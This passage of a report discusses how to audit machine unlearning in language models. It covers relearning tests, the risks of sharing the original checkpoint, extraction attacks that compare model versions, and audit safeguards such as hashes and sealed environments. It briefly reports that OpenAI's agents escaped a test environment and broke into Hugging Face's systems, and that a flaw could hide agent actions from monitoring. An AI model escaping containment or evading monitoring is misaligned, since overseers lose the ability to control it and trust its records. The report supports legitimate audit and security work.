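The activation audit was partly right about RMU's rank, since only TAR recovered less among the eight methods Che and colleagues compared. An auditor might reasonably use activations to choose which of several unlearned models to examine further, but a low reading doesn't justify skipping the relearning test.

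### When a model relearns less than the reference

Some unlearned models relearn more slowly than a model that never had the knowledge. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits and male faces from a generator of celebrity portraits. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and measured how much more often it produced the forgotten category. They divided this change by the same change in a reference model trained only on the retained images. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model relearned more than the reference did.

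| Forgotten category | Unlearned models tested | Change relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 6 | 0 to 0.315 |
| Male faces | 4 | 1.33 to 1.53 |

Every unlearned model still had a head start in relearning faces, but none did in relearning digits. All four methods tested on faces were also among the six tested on digits, so a method's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

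The lowest ratio is misleading because it belongs to a model that gradient ascent had severely damaged. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, had risen from 20.7 to 612. The model with the ratio of 0.315 was also badly damaged. But the four other digit models produced images nearly as good as the original's and still had ratios between 0.26 and 0.29, so damage can't explain the whole result.

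Chance might explain some of this result. Each ratio comes from one run, with 128 generated images per measurement, so each measured frequency is uncertain by up to about 9 percentage points. All the models in a row also share one reference run. If that reference relearned unusually fast or slowly, every ratio in the row would shift in the same direction.

In the recovered-share formula, a model that relearns less than the ignorant one gets a negative share. If the unlearned model in the opening case reached only 31% while the ignorant model reached 35% (illustrative), the share would be −4/30, or about −13%. Since the unlearned model can't retain less of the material than a model that never learned it, a more likely explanation is that the unlearning left an obstacle, such as scrambled activations, that further training must first undo. Training longer or with different settings might show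 whether the knowledge is gone or still present.

Deeb and Roger encountered such an obstacle in RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many training settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR, which has a similar purpose, gave their image classifiers no extra protection. An auditor should therefore treat unusually slow relearning as a reason to test more widely, particularly if the developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning.

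Further fine-tuning may fail to reveal knowledge that a model retains after unlearning. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned entire classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore accuracy on those classes, but the activations for those images still formed a distinct cluster. The researchers averaged the activations of a few images from a forgotten class and used the average to rebuild the final layer's weights for that class. This restored the lost accuracy, sometimes with a single image, and lowered accuracy on the other classes by no more than one percentage point.

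This test also needs an ignorant model, one never trained on the class, for comparison. The technique comes from prototypical networks, which recognise new classes from a few examples, so a good classifier might group the class's images together and do well without having seen the class before. Without the comparison, high accuracy after the attack could reflect general skill at telling images apart.

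Ha and colleagues also note that retraining is only a partial standard for forgetting a whole class or concept. Leaving out a set of examples removes their influence, but a model may still learn the concept from other data. Similarly, a model not trained on a dangerous paper might infer part of its content from general biology. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could also answer hazard questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

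A model with a recovered share of zero can therefore still be unsafe. For example, suppose the unlearned and ignorant models both reached 55% after a short round of fine-tuning. The developer could correctly say that unlearning had worked as well as leaving the documents out of training, but the unlearned model would still score only ten points below the original. The auditor should therefore report the score alongside the share.

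## The risk created by another copy of the original

An auditor who compares two models' weights, activations or relearning speed needs the original checkpoint in some form, and the simplest arrangement is for the developer to send a copy. The argument against sending one has three premises:

1. The original holds the hazardous knowledge at full strength. In the opening case it answers 65% of the questions correctly without any attack or extra training.
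2. Nobody can recall a copied file. A developer can cancel a login or shut down a server, but it can't delete a file from a computer that someone else controls.
3. Every additional holder is another organisation that can lose the file.

If all three are true, each copy makes a permanent leak more likely. How much that matters depends on how much more likely it becomes, and on what a thief could get from the file but not elsewhere.

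### The chance of losing the file

Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of a breach each year and the auditor has a 5% chance (both figures are illustrative, as are all those calculated from them). If the two breaches are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so the chance of at least one is 6.9%. For any number of holders with yearly risks $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the formula is

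$$P(\text{at least one breach})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The table extends the calculation to more auditors, each with a 5% risk, and to a longer period.

| Who holds the original | Breach within one year | Breach within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Developer and one auditor | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Developer and three auditors | 16.0% | 58.1% |

How long a holder keeps the file matters as much as the number of holders. An auditor who deletes the file and every backup after one month adds about 0.4 percentage points to the developer's 2% risk, instead of 4.9.

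Even if the two breaches are not independent, the chance of at least one must lie between 5% and 7%, because it equals 2% plus 5% minus the chance of both. Two organisations that rely on the same faulty software are more likely to suffer breaches together. If the individual risks stay at 2% and 5%, this makes the chance of at least one breach slightly lower than it would be under independence.

Sharing the file can change the individual risks, which the assumption obscures. The auditor may receive login details for the developer's systems and learn how the developer stores its models, and someone who breaks into the auditor's systems can use both against the developer. If this raised the developer's own risk from 2% to 4%, the total would be 8.8%. The auditor's 5% might rise too, because an organisation becomes a more attractive target once people know it holds a dangerous model.

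In 2026, a breach at one company helped outsiders reach another company's model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, the group relied on someone who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, and guessed the model's online location using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source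 tool that a different group had compromised.

Estimating the risks at Anthropic, the evaluator and Mercor separately and multiplying them, as in the formula, would have missed this route. Most of the details come from Bloomberg's unnamed source and documents Bloomberg saw. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access had gone further.

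### How outsiders get hold of models

Breaches are only one way to lose control of a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories. The report, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The last column of the table below applies each category to the original checkpoint.

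| Risk | What happens, after Hurel and colleagues | Example with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | A thief takes the file from the auditor's server |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Audit documents reveal which data gave the model its knowledge |
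| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for example by removing its safety controls | Someone with the weights trains away any remaining refusals |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets past the safety controls with prompts | A user of a hosted original talks it out of refusing |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake or weak protection reveals sensitive material | An employee leaves the file in an open folder |
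| Credential compromise | An adversary obtains a third party's login details | An outsider logs in as the auditor |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the authorised period and someone exploits it | The auditor's login still works a year after the audit |

Hurel and colleagues say these risks could lead to weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm. They also describe imitating a model through repeated queries as one of dozens of documented attacks on model weights, citing *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Every holder has to defend against all of these attacks, because an attacker needs only one to work.

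The categories are a useful checklist, but they can't supply real values for the 2% and 5%. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, that companies disclose few incidents and that their examples don't necessarily involve outside evaluators. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

The closest precedent for losing an auditor's copy is the leak of the first version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, where users pass copies of files to one another. Hurel and colleagues count this as accidental exposure, although Meta sent the files on purpose and someone presumably chose to post them. Vetting the recipients didn't prevent the leak, and Meta could not delete the copies. A single auditor under contract should be easier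 to control than a group of researchers, so a leak is less likely, but it would be just as permanent.

The cases found from 2025 and 2026 of someone misusing an evaluator's or vendor's access all concerned models that stayed on the developer's servers. None involved an original checkpoint or a copied file. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes one case, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Contractors at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it to reach Mythos Preview. Their access lasted several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for two of those weeks. This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported, but Clubic doesn't connect the two.

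Anthropic ended that access within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company. It could because the contractors were using a model on Anthropic's own servers, whereas Meta had no comparable way to cut off access to LLaMA. This contrast is the best practical support for the premise that a copied file is worse than a misused login.

But hosting a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice misuse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covers another finding of the same report. According to Clubic, a setting meant for internal use had for 11 months switched off the biology filters and the record of their alerts on platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. Many of the companies that recruited these contractors had vetting too weak to stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

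Anthropic later had another model screen all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and a manual review of the remaining 62 found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from very low to low but not negligible, and considered it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. A developer that hosts the original for an auditor can cut off access quickly only if its monitoring works.

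### What a thief gains over the unlearned model

The harm from a stolen original depends on what the thief could have done without it. Suppose the thief already has the unlearned model's weights and can fine-tune them. The original then adds

$$s_o-s_u=(1-R)(s_o-s_i)$$

points on the hazard test. This is the recovered-share formula from the relearning test, rearranged, with $s_o$, $s_u$ and $s_i$ again standing for the scores of the original, unlearned and ignorant models.

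In the illustrative learning curves, the unlearned model was back at 58% after 100 steps. The original was at 65%, so another copy of it would add only 7 points. If removal had succeeded, the unlearned model would have reached only 35%, the same as the ignorant model, and a copy of the original would have added 30 points.

If unlearning was shallow, as relearning tests often find, a thief with the unlearned weights can easily recover the knowledge and has little reason to steal the original. For instance, Che and colleagues' ELM model returned to the original's score after tampering. If unlearning succeeded, the original would give the thief the whole capability that the developer removed, so protecting it matters most in this case.

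The developer and the auditor have to agree on security for the original before the audit has tested the claim that unlearning worked. The cautious course is to assume that the claim is true and protect the file accordingly. An auditor can't infer much from a developer's refusal to share the original, because the developer may fear a leak, which would do it the most damage if the claim is true, or may be hiding that the claim is false.

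All of this assumes that the thief can get the unlearned weights. When the developer keeps those private too, outsiders can only send prompts, and the original is worth stealing even if unlearning was shallow. In Che and colleagues' results for RMU, the original scored 70% with no attack, while the RMU model reached 57% after the best tampering attack and 34% after the best prompt attack. Stealing the original would therefore gain 13 percentage points for someone who already had the RMU model's weights, and 36 for someone who could only query it.

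However, multiple-choice scores are a crude measure of danger. The knowledge behind a 13-point gain could include the one step that a would-be attacker couldn't work out, or nothing of practical use.

### The developer's own copy and open models

On the illustrative figures, the auditor's copy more than triples the yearly chance of a loss. The developer's own copy already carries a 2% risk, which turning the auditor away would not reduce, and developers have reasons to keep the original, such as serving it to approved virologists.

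The security argument for refusing to share the original is weaker when the auditor has excellent security. If, for illustration, the yearly risk at the auditor were 0.2%, the total would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%. If a developer still refused while giving many customers access to the original, its security argument would be hard to take seriously, though it could fairly reply that customers send questions and never receive the file.

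Another objection is that comparable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may already exist. The thief's gain should then be measured against the best alternative:

$$\text{gain}=s_o-\max(s_u,\;s_{\text{open}})$$

where $s_{\text{open}}$ is the score of the best open model after similar fine-tuning. If an open model does as well as the original, the stolen file adds nothing on that test. This is roughly the situation in the opening case. Its original scores 65%, and Zephyr-7B, which anyone can download, scored 65.5% on the same kind of biology questions before Li and colleagues unlearned it.

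The objection is weaker for a leading closed model. Such a model might guide someone through a difficult laboratory procedure much better than Zephyr, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal that. An auditor can check by giving the strongest open models longer, more practical tasks and asking the developer for the original's results on the same tasks. If the open models match those results, the original needs much less protection than the opening argument implies.

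Open models also improve, so although a theft cannot be undone, the file becomes less valuable to the thief as better alternatives become available. The irreversibility in the second premise is therefore most serious while the original is clearly ahead of anything people can download.

### What the two versions reveal together

Most comparisons in an audit require both models, and someone who steals both can learn things they couldn't learn from either alone. The models are like two editions of a long book, identical except that the publisher cut some passages from the newer one. The old edition contains those passages but doesn't mark them, and the new edition neither contains nor lists them. A reader with both editions can compare them and find the cuts.

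Comparing the original model's predictions with the unlearned model's is similar to comparing a complete book with a copy that has pages missing, although language models don't store text as a book does. The original's predictions reflect everything it learned, so where they differ from the unlearned model's, the difference points to what the forget set contributed.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues measured how much this helps someone extract forgotten text. They fine-tuned two small open models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on several collections of text. They made the unlearned versions by repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting models without a tenth of the text. This is exact unlearning, at least of the fine-tuning data, so the unlearned weights retained nothing from fine-tuning on the forgotten text.

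They then gave the attacker the beginning of each forgotten item and counted how often the attacker reproduced the rest word for word.

| Forgotten text | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers from WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers from WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| News articles from MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
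| News articles from MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors from TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors from TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Having both models helped in every case, and on the WMDP text it nearly tripled the success rate for Phi-1.5. The gain for Llama2-7B was much smaller, at 2.5 percentage points.

These results are weak evidence about the risk of recovering weapons information. Despite the WMDP label, the text came from general biology papers in the benchmark's retain set, so it wasn't hazardous. The models had learned it in two or three passes of fine-tuning, and the attacker already knew the first half of every sentence. Even with both models, the attacker recovered fewer than 20% of the sentences exactly.

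The gains were also smaller when Wu and colleagues replaced exact unlearning with the approximate methods that developers use. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the rate was 7.0% with the original alone. With both models, it was 12.0% after exact unlearning, between 7.3% and 8.0% after versions of NPO, and at most 9.0% after versions of gradient ascent. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to methods that harm the model's other abilities, which also blurs the difference between the two versions. Cleaner unlearning therefore makes the comparison more revealing, and successful removal also makes the original more valuable to steal.

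A thief who wants hazardous knowledge gains little from comparing the original checkpoint with the unlearned model, or from recovering the exact wording of the original's source papers, because the thief can already get answers from the original. The comparison could still show which topics the developer considered dangerous enough to remove, and so where to look.

Recovering the exact wording of a record can be enough to violate someone's privacy. Wu and colleagues also invented 1,000 patient records and made a model forget 100 of them. An attacker who knew some details about a patient recovered the rest of the record exactly in 14% of cases with the original model alone, and in 21% with both the original and the unlearned model. If those had been real patients who had asked for deletion, releasing the unlearned model would have made them easier to expose for anyone who had kept the original.

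The attacker in these experiments needs only the two models' output probabilities, not their weights. Withholding the weights from an auditor therefore doesn't remove this risk if the auditor can still collect detailed probabilities from both versions. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, the extraction rate fell only slightly. Adding enough random noise during training largely cancelled the advantage of having both models, but severely damaged performance on the retained text.

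Keeping the original secret doesn't fully protect the list of removed topics either. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (September 2026), Au, Kurmanji and colleagues reported that an attacker could use a model's text replies alone to work out which questions it had unlearned. They tested three unlearning methods that make a model refuse questions about the forgotten material, and the unusual refusals revealed the topic. When they had made a model forget one subject, such as an invented author, the attack identified it in every run. It then reconstructed an average of 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark.

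The attack recovers questions, though the answers may stay hidden. On one benchmark, models unlearned with NPO revealed none of the wording of the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96% of the questions. Recovering the questions can be harmful in itself. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose refusal to discuss a particular patient and HIV treatment suggests a connection between them.

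Their attacker had some help. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the data came from benchmarks, and the attacker knew the questions that the developer had kept, which also mentioned the forgotten subjects. About a third or more of the reconstructed questions were wrong. An unlearning method that produces no distinctive refusals might also reveal less. But where unlearning works by refusal, anyone who can send the deployed model questions may already be able to learn much of what the developer removed. The developer therefore can't justify withholding the original solely because comparing the two models would reveal that information.

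## Getting the comparison without handing over a copy

A developer can let an auditor compare the unlearned model with the original checkpoint without sending a copy of the original, because nearly every comparison produces a number that someone can calculate where the checkpoint is already stored. The table lists what each comparison needs from the original and how to supply it with the least exposure.

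| Comparison | What it needs from the original | Least exposing way to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard test | Answers to the auditor's questions | Developer asks the questions and returns the answers |
| Log-probability gap | Probability of each token in a fixed answer | Developer returns one average per answer |
| L2 distance | All the weights, next to the unlearned ones | Developer returns one figure |
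| Linear mode connectivity | All the weights, for mixing | Developer returns one test score per mixture |
| Parameter restoration | Selected parameters to copy across | Auditor names the parameters, developer returns the score |
| Activation patching | A run with some activations overwritten | Auditor's code runs on the developer's machines and returns the fall in log-probability |
| Similarity of activations | Activations on chosen texts | The same, with one figure per layer |
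| Relearning test | The score after fine-tuning | Developer fine-tunes on the auditor's data and hosts the result |
| Deliberately suppressed copy | Permission to fine-tune, then to test | The same, and the developer deletes the copy afterwards |

The auditor doesn't need to hold the file for any row. Less detailed numbers are safer for the developer to share. Wu and colleagues found that someone with detailed output probabilities from both models can extract forgotten text more easily, so an average per answer is better than a figure for every token. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets.

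An advantage of holding the file is that the auditor can follow up an odd result without asking anyone. In parameter restoration, for example, the effect of copying one group of parameters should guide which group the auditor copies next. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that offer some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the weights. These would let the auditor follow up results in this way, though the developer would have to build and staff them.

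### Five arrangements, from least to most exposing

The original is least exposed when the developer runs the auditor's tests itself and sends back the results, because nobody new gets access to the file. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls it reasonable for a model's owner to take on the burden of producing such evidence, since the owner benefits from a favourable audit and usually has far more computing power than the auditor. The drawback is that the auditor sees only what the developer reports.

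Remote access lets the auditor query the original while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators already work this way with less restricted versions of models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after querying both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers access to early checkpoints. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also lists access to versions without harmlessness training or filters. Hosting an original checkpoint for an auditor would therefore require nothing technically new. If the developer also accepts training data from the auditor, the relearning test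 can be done remotely too.

The auditor can also work on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each group sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". The researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an AI agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

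The pilot shows that outsiders can find serious problems without taking any material away, though they may have to let the developer limit what they disclose. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

A sealed computing environment protects the file from the auditor with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The developer loads the original, the auditor loads the test code, and only the agreed results come out. In the developer's own data centre, this can expose less than having the auditor work at a desk on site. In an outside data centre, an encrypted copy leaves the developer's premises, and its safety depends on the hardware and on whoever holds the keys.

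Sending the weights exposes the original most, because the developer can't recall the copy.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to the security risks they consider. Read access means inspecting weights and activations, and write access means changing them, including by fine-tuning. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps but isn't the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

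| Risk | Query access | Read access | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
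| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

They conclude that write access carries the most risk overall, and they describe the ratings as indicative. For an original checkpoint, read access is probably worse. Write access is rated high largely because someone could corrupt a model other people use or strip out its safety controls. A fine-tuned copy that the developer hosts for one audit and then deletes has no other users. The original in the opening case also answers hazardous questions without any attack, so it has little protection to remove. Theft and accidental exposure matter far more, and they are the two risks for which read access is rated high.

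A developer that will fine-tune the original on request but never release its weights therefore offers a relatively safe form of access. The auditor could still misuse the model's answers, so the developer should log the sessions. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening staff, using environments that block file exports, and making login details expire automatically.

### Checking that the original is genuine

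Under any of these arrangements, the developer could present some other model as the original. Even an auditor who receives the weights can't tell by looking at them whether they were saved immediately before unlearning.

A dishonest developer could gain a lot from a substitute. In the illustrative relearning curves, the unlearned model scored 58% after 100 steps, the ignorant model 35% and the original 65%, which gave a recovered share of 77%. If the developer passed off a stronger model that scored 85% as the original, the share would fall to

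$$R=\frac{58-35}{85-35}=46\%.$$

Submitting a checkpoint from earlier in training would make unlearning appear to have changed the weights more than it did. A developer whose model never had much knowledge of virology could also train a copy on hazardous material, present it as the pre-unlearning checkpoint, and claim to have removed the knowledge.

Asking the model questions is a weak defence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that differences between related models can be subtle, and that a provider can easily hide them by changing the prompt or editing the replies. An audited system can also change without proven intent to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

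Deeper access can help expose false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes replaced a model's real response to a query with its response to a different input. They varied how many layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a detection model it could train. Access to the layers was decisive for detecting these swaps, and the early layers helped most. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access.

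Neither task was an unlearning audit, and the models were tiny compared with a chatbot. Still, the results suggest that an auditor has good reason to ask for activations if they suspect false answers, but can ask more questions instead if they trust the developer.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash can at least hold the developer to one file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The string also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can publish it. An audit could use it as follows:

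1. Just before unlearning, the developer calculates the original's hash and gives it to an outsider, who records the date.
2. After unlearning, the developer does the same for the unlearned model.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test questions.
4. The computer that runs the tests recalculates both hashes from the files it has loaded, and the auditor checks that they match the recorded ones.

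The order matters because a developer that saw the questions first could train either model with them in mind. Similarly, the guarantees in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* let the auditor rely on evidence from an untrusted owner only if the owner can't change the model after learning the audit questions.

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed on the recorded date, but not that it was the original. A developer that planned ahead could have recorded the hash of a substitute. If the developer records a hash only when the auditor arrives, it proves nothing about the time before unlearning. A hash also can't show which data produced the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues argued. In practice, saving the same model in a different number format also changes the hash.

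The auditor can make it much harder to pass off a substitute as the original checkpoint by having the developer repeat the unlearning. Fan and colleagues' runs took only 125 steps, so this need not take much compute. Before the audit, the developer would record hashes of the forget set, the retain set and the training settings. It would then rerun the procedure from the supposed original while the auditor watched. If the result matched the unlearned model, apart from small rounding differences, the auditor could conclude that the unlearned model came from that checkpoint. A stronger model substituted for the original would almost certainly produce a different result.

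If the public or an earlier evaluator recorded the original's answers before unlearning, the auditor can also put the same questions to the supposed original and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

### Proving which file produced the numbers

The hash check in step 4 provides little assurance if the developer controls the computer, because the developer could hash one file and run the tests on another. A sealed environment can address this problem through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. If that statement includes the recorded hash and the hash of the auditor's test code, the auditor can link the results to the file without seeing the weights.

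Google has tried this on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a pilot with AVERI, an AI auditing institute. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the pilot, which ran the model inside Google Cloud's Confidential Space. It fell short of its design in two ways. Running the model entirely on open-source components was too large an engineering task, so some proprietary code remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the auditor still had to trust the company it was auditing.

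According to the pilot's report, most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The report put the extra computation at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. An unlearning audit would probably need more review, because a relearning test also requires training code inside the sealed environment.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer would prove mathematically that a particular calculation on the hashed weights gave a particular result, without revealing anything else about the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that sealed environments and zero-knowledge proofs probably both had to become more efficient on large computations, and easier to operate, before developers could use them reliably at scale.

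The auditor also needs to know that the public is using the same unlearned model the auditor tested. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider attaches a cryptographic commitment to each answer, which commits it to a record of the model's internal features. A verifier later checks a few positions in a random sample of sessions. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each position and ten positions per session, at most 10% of honest sessions would raise an alarm. The method doesn't cover unaudited sessions, or a provider that retrains its whole model to pass the published checks.

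### When the developer distrusts the auditor too

The developer may worry that the auditor will learn more than the audit requires. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, studied what happens when both sides have reason for suspicion. Their developer may carry out only part of the unlearning. If $\Delta$ is the full change that honest unlearning would make to the original weights $\theta_o$, the developer releases

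$$\theta_\eta=\theta_o+\eta\,\Delta,\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1.$$

At $\eta=1$ the unlearning is complete, and at $\eta=0$ the developer has done nothing. The auditor knows the forget set and can query the released model, but can't see any weights or query the original model. The auditor follows the rules but would also like to find out whether a particular record is in the retained training data.

Tang and colleagues proved that an auditor can't reliably catch incomplete unlearning without learning something about some of the retained records. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that incomplete unlearning passes the audit and $\alpha'$ the chance that complete unlearning fails it. Let $\beta$ be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether the record was in the training data, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is certainty. Then, apart from terms that shrink as the training set grows,

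$$\beta\ge\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha').$$

The number $\kappa$ is larger when the record affects the model in much the same way as the forget set does, and when the record's effect is large compared with the whole forget set's.

Skipping part of the unlearning shifts the weights slightly, and so does training on one extra record. The auditor can detect either shift only through the model's answers. When both shifts point the same way, a question that reveals one tends to reveal the other. Tang and colleagues estimate that $\kappa$ is at least 0.2 for the most exposed record when the forget set is up to a tenth of the data. If the audit makes each type of error 5% of the time (an illustrative figure), the auditor's advantage on that record is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

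Adding noise to the answers protects the record but makes incomplete unlearning harder to detect, and asking more questions undoes both effects.

The proof covers only convex models, a simple class in which training has a single best solution. Small neural networks trained on shopping records and on images showed the same tendency, but without a clean curve. Even in the convex models, most records had little in common with the forget set, so the risk fell mainly on the few records that did.

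This disclosure matters most when the retained data is personal. In an audit of hazardous knowledge, the auditor might learn that a particular document was in the training data, which could embarrass the developer but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The theorem also covers only audits that rely on queries. If the developer reran the unlearning from the original model in front of the auditor, a partial update would be obvious, because the released model would have changed less than the rerun one.

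### What auditors can get now

No published audit appears to have compared a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, before and after unlearning. Agreements that OpenAI announced with four outside evaluators in November 2026 would allow such an audit in principle. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators can receive materials including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the task. But none of the announced tasks involves unlearning. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in a large training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

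Mother Jones criticised the agreements as too limited. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they can speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo will spend four months at the company, but OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

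The security exception could easily block an unlearning audit, because an original checkpoint that contains hazardous biology knowledge is among the clearest security risks a developer could cite. An auditor who wants to test that checkpoint should get a specific promise of access in the contract.

Working on the premises doesn't guarantee access to the right model either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

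The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might give an auditor a stronger claim to access. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, which Hurel and colleagues summarize as including "unmitigated versions where appropriate". A developer that presents unlearning as a safety measure can hardly deny that the pre-unlearning checkpoint is an unmitigated version.

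But the developer could reply that the code concerns the model it is putting on the market. On that view, the least mitigated version would be the unlearned model without refusal training or filters, and the original would be a different model. The words "where appropriate" leave room for this argument, and the code doesn't define appropriate access. The wording could reasonably cover an original checkpoint, but it doesn't clearly oblige a developer to provide one. Even if it did, the developer wouldn't have to send the file, because remote queries would also count as access.

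### How long to keep the original

After the audit, the developer has to decide whether to keep the original. Deleting every copy ends the risk of theft but also prevents anyone from repeating the audit. This matters because a better relearning method might later recover knowledge that the first audit missed, and an auditor would want to try it on a model known to have that knowledge.

After the original is deleted, the auditor can still fine-tune the unlearned model and compare its score with the original's recorded 65%. If a suspicious file appears online, the recorded hash can show whether it is an exact copy of the original. But nobody can ask the original new questions, patch its activations or make new suppressed copies of it. Methods such as *TAPE* (2025), which judge unlearning solely from the differences between the models before and after, would no longer work.

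Deletion is also hard to verify, since no test can rule out another copy. The auditor can inspect storage records and the developer can sign a contract, but both sides still rely on trust.

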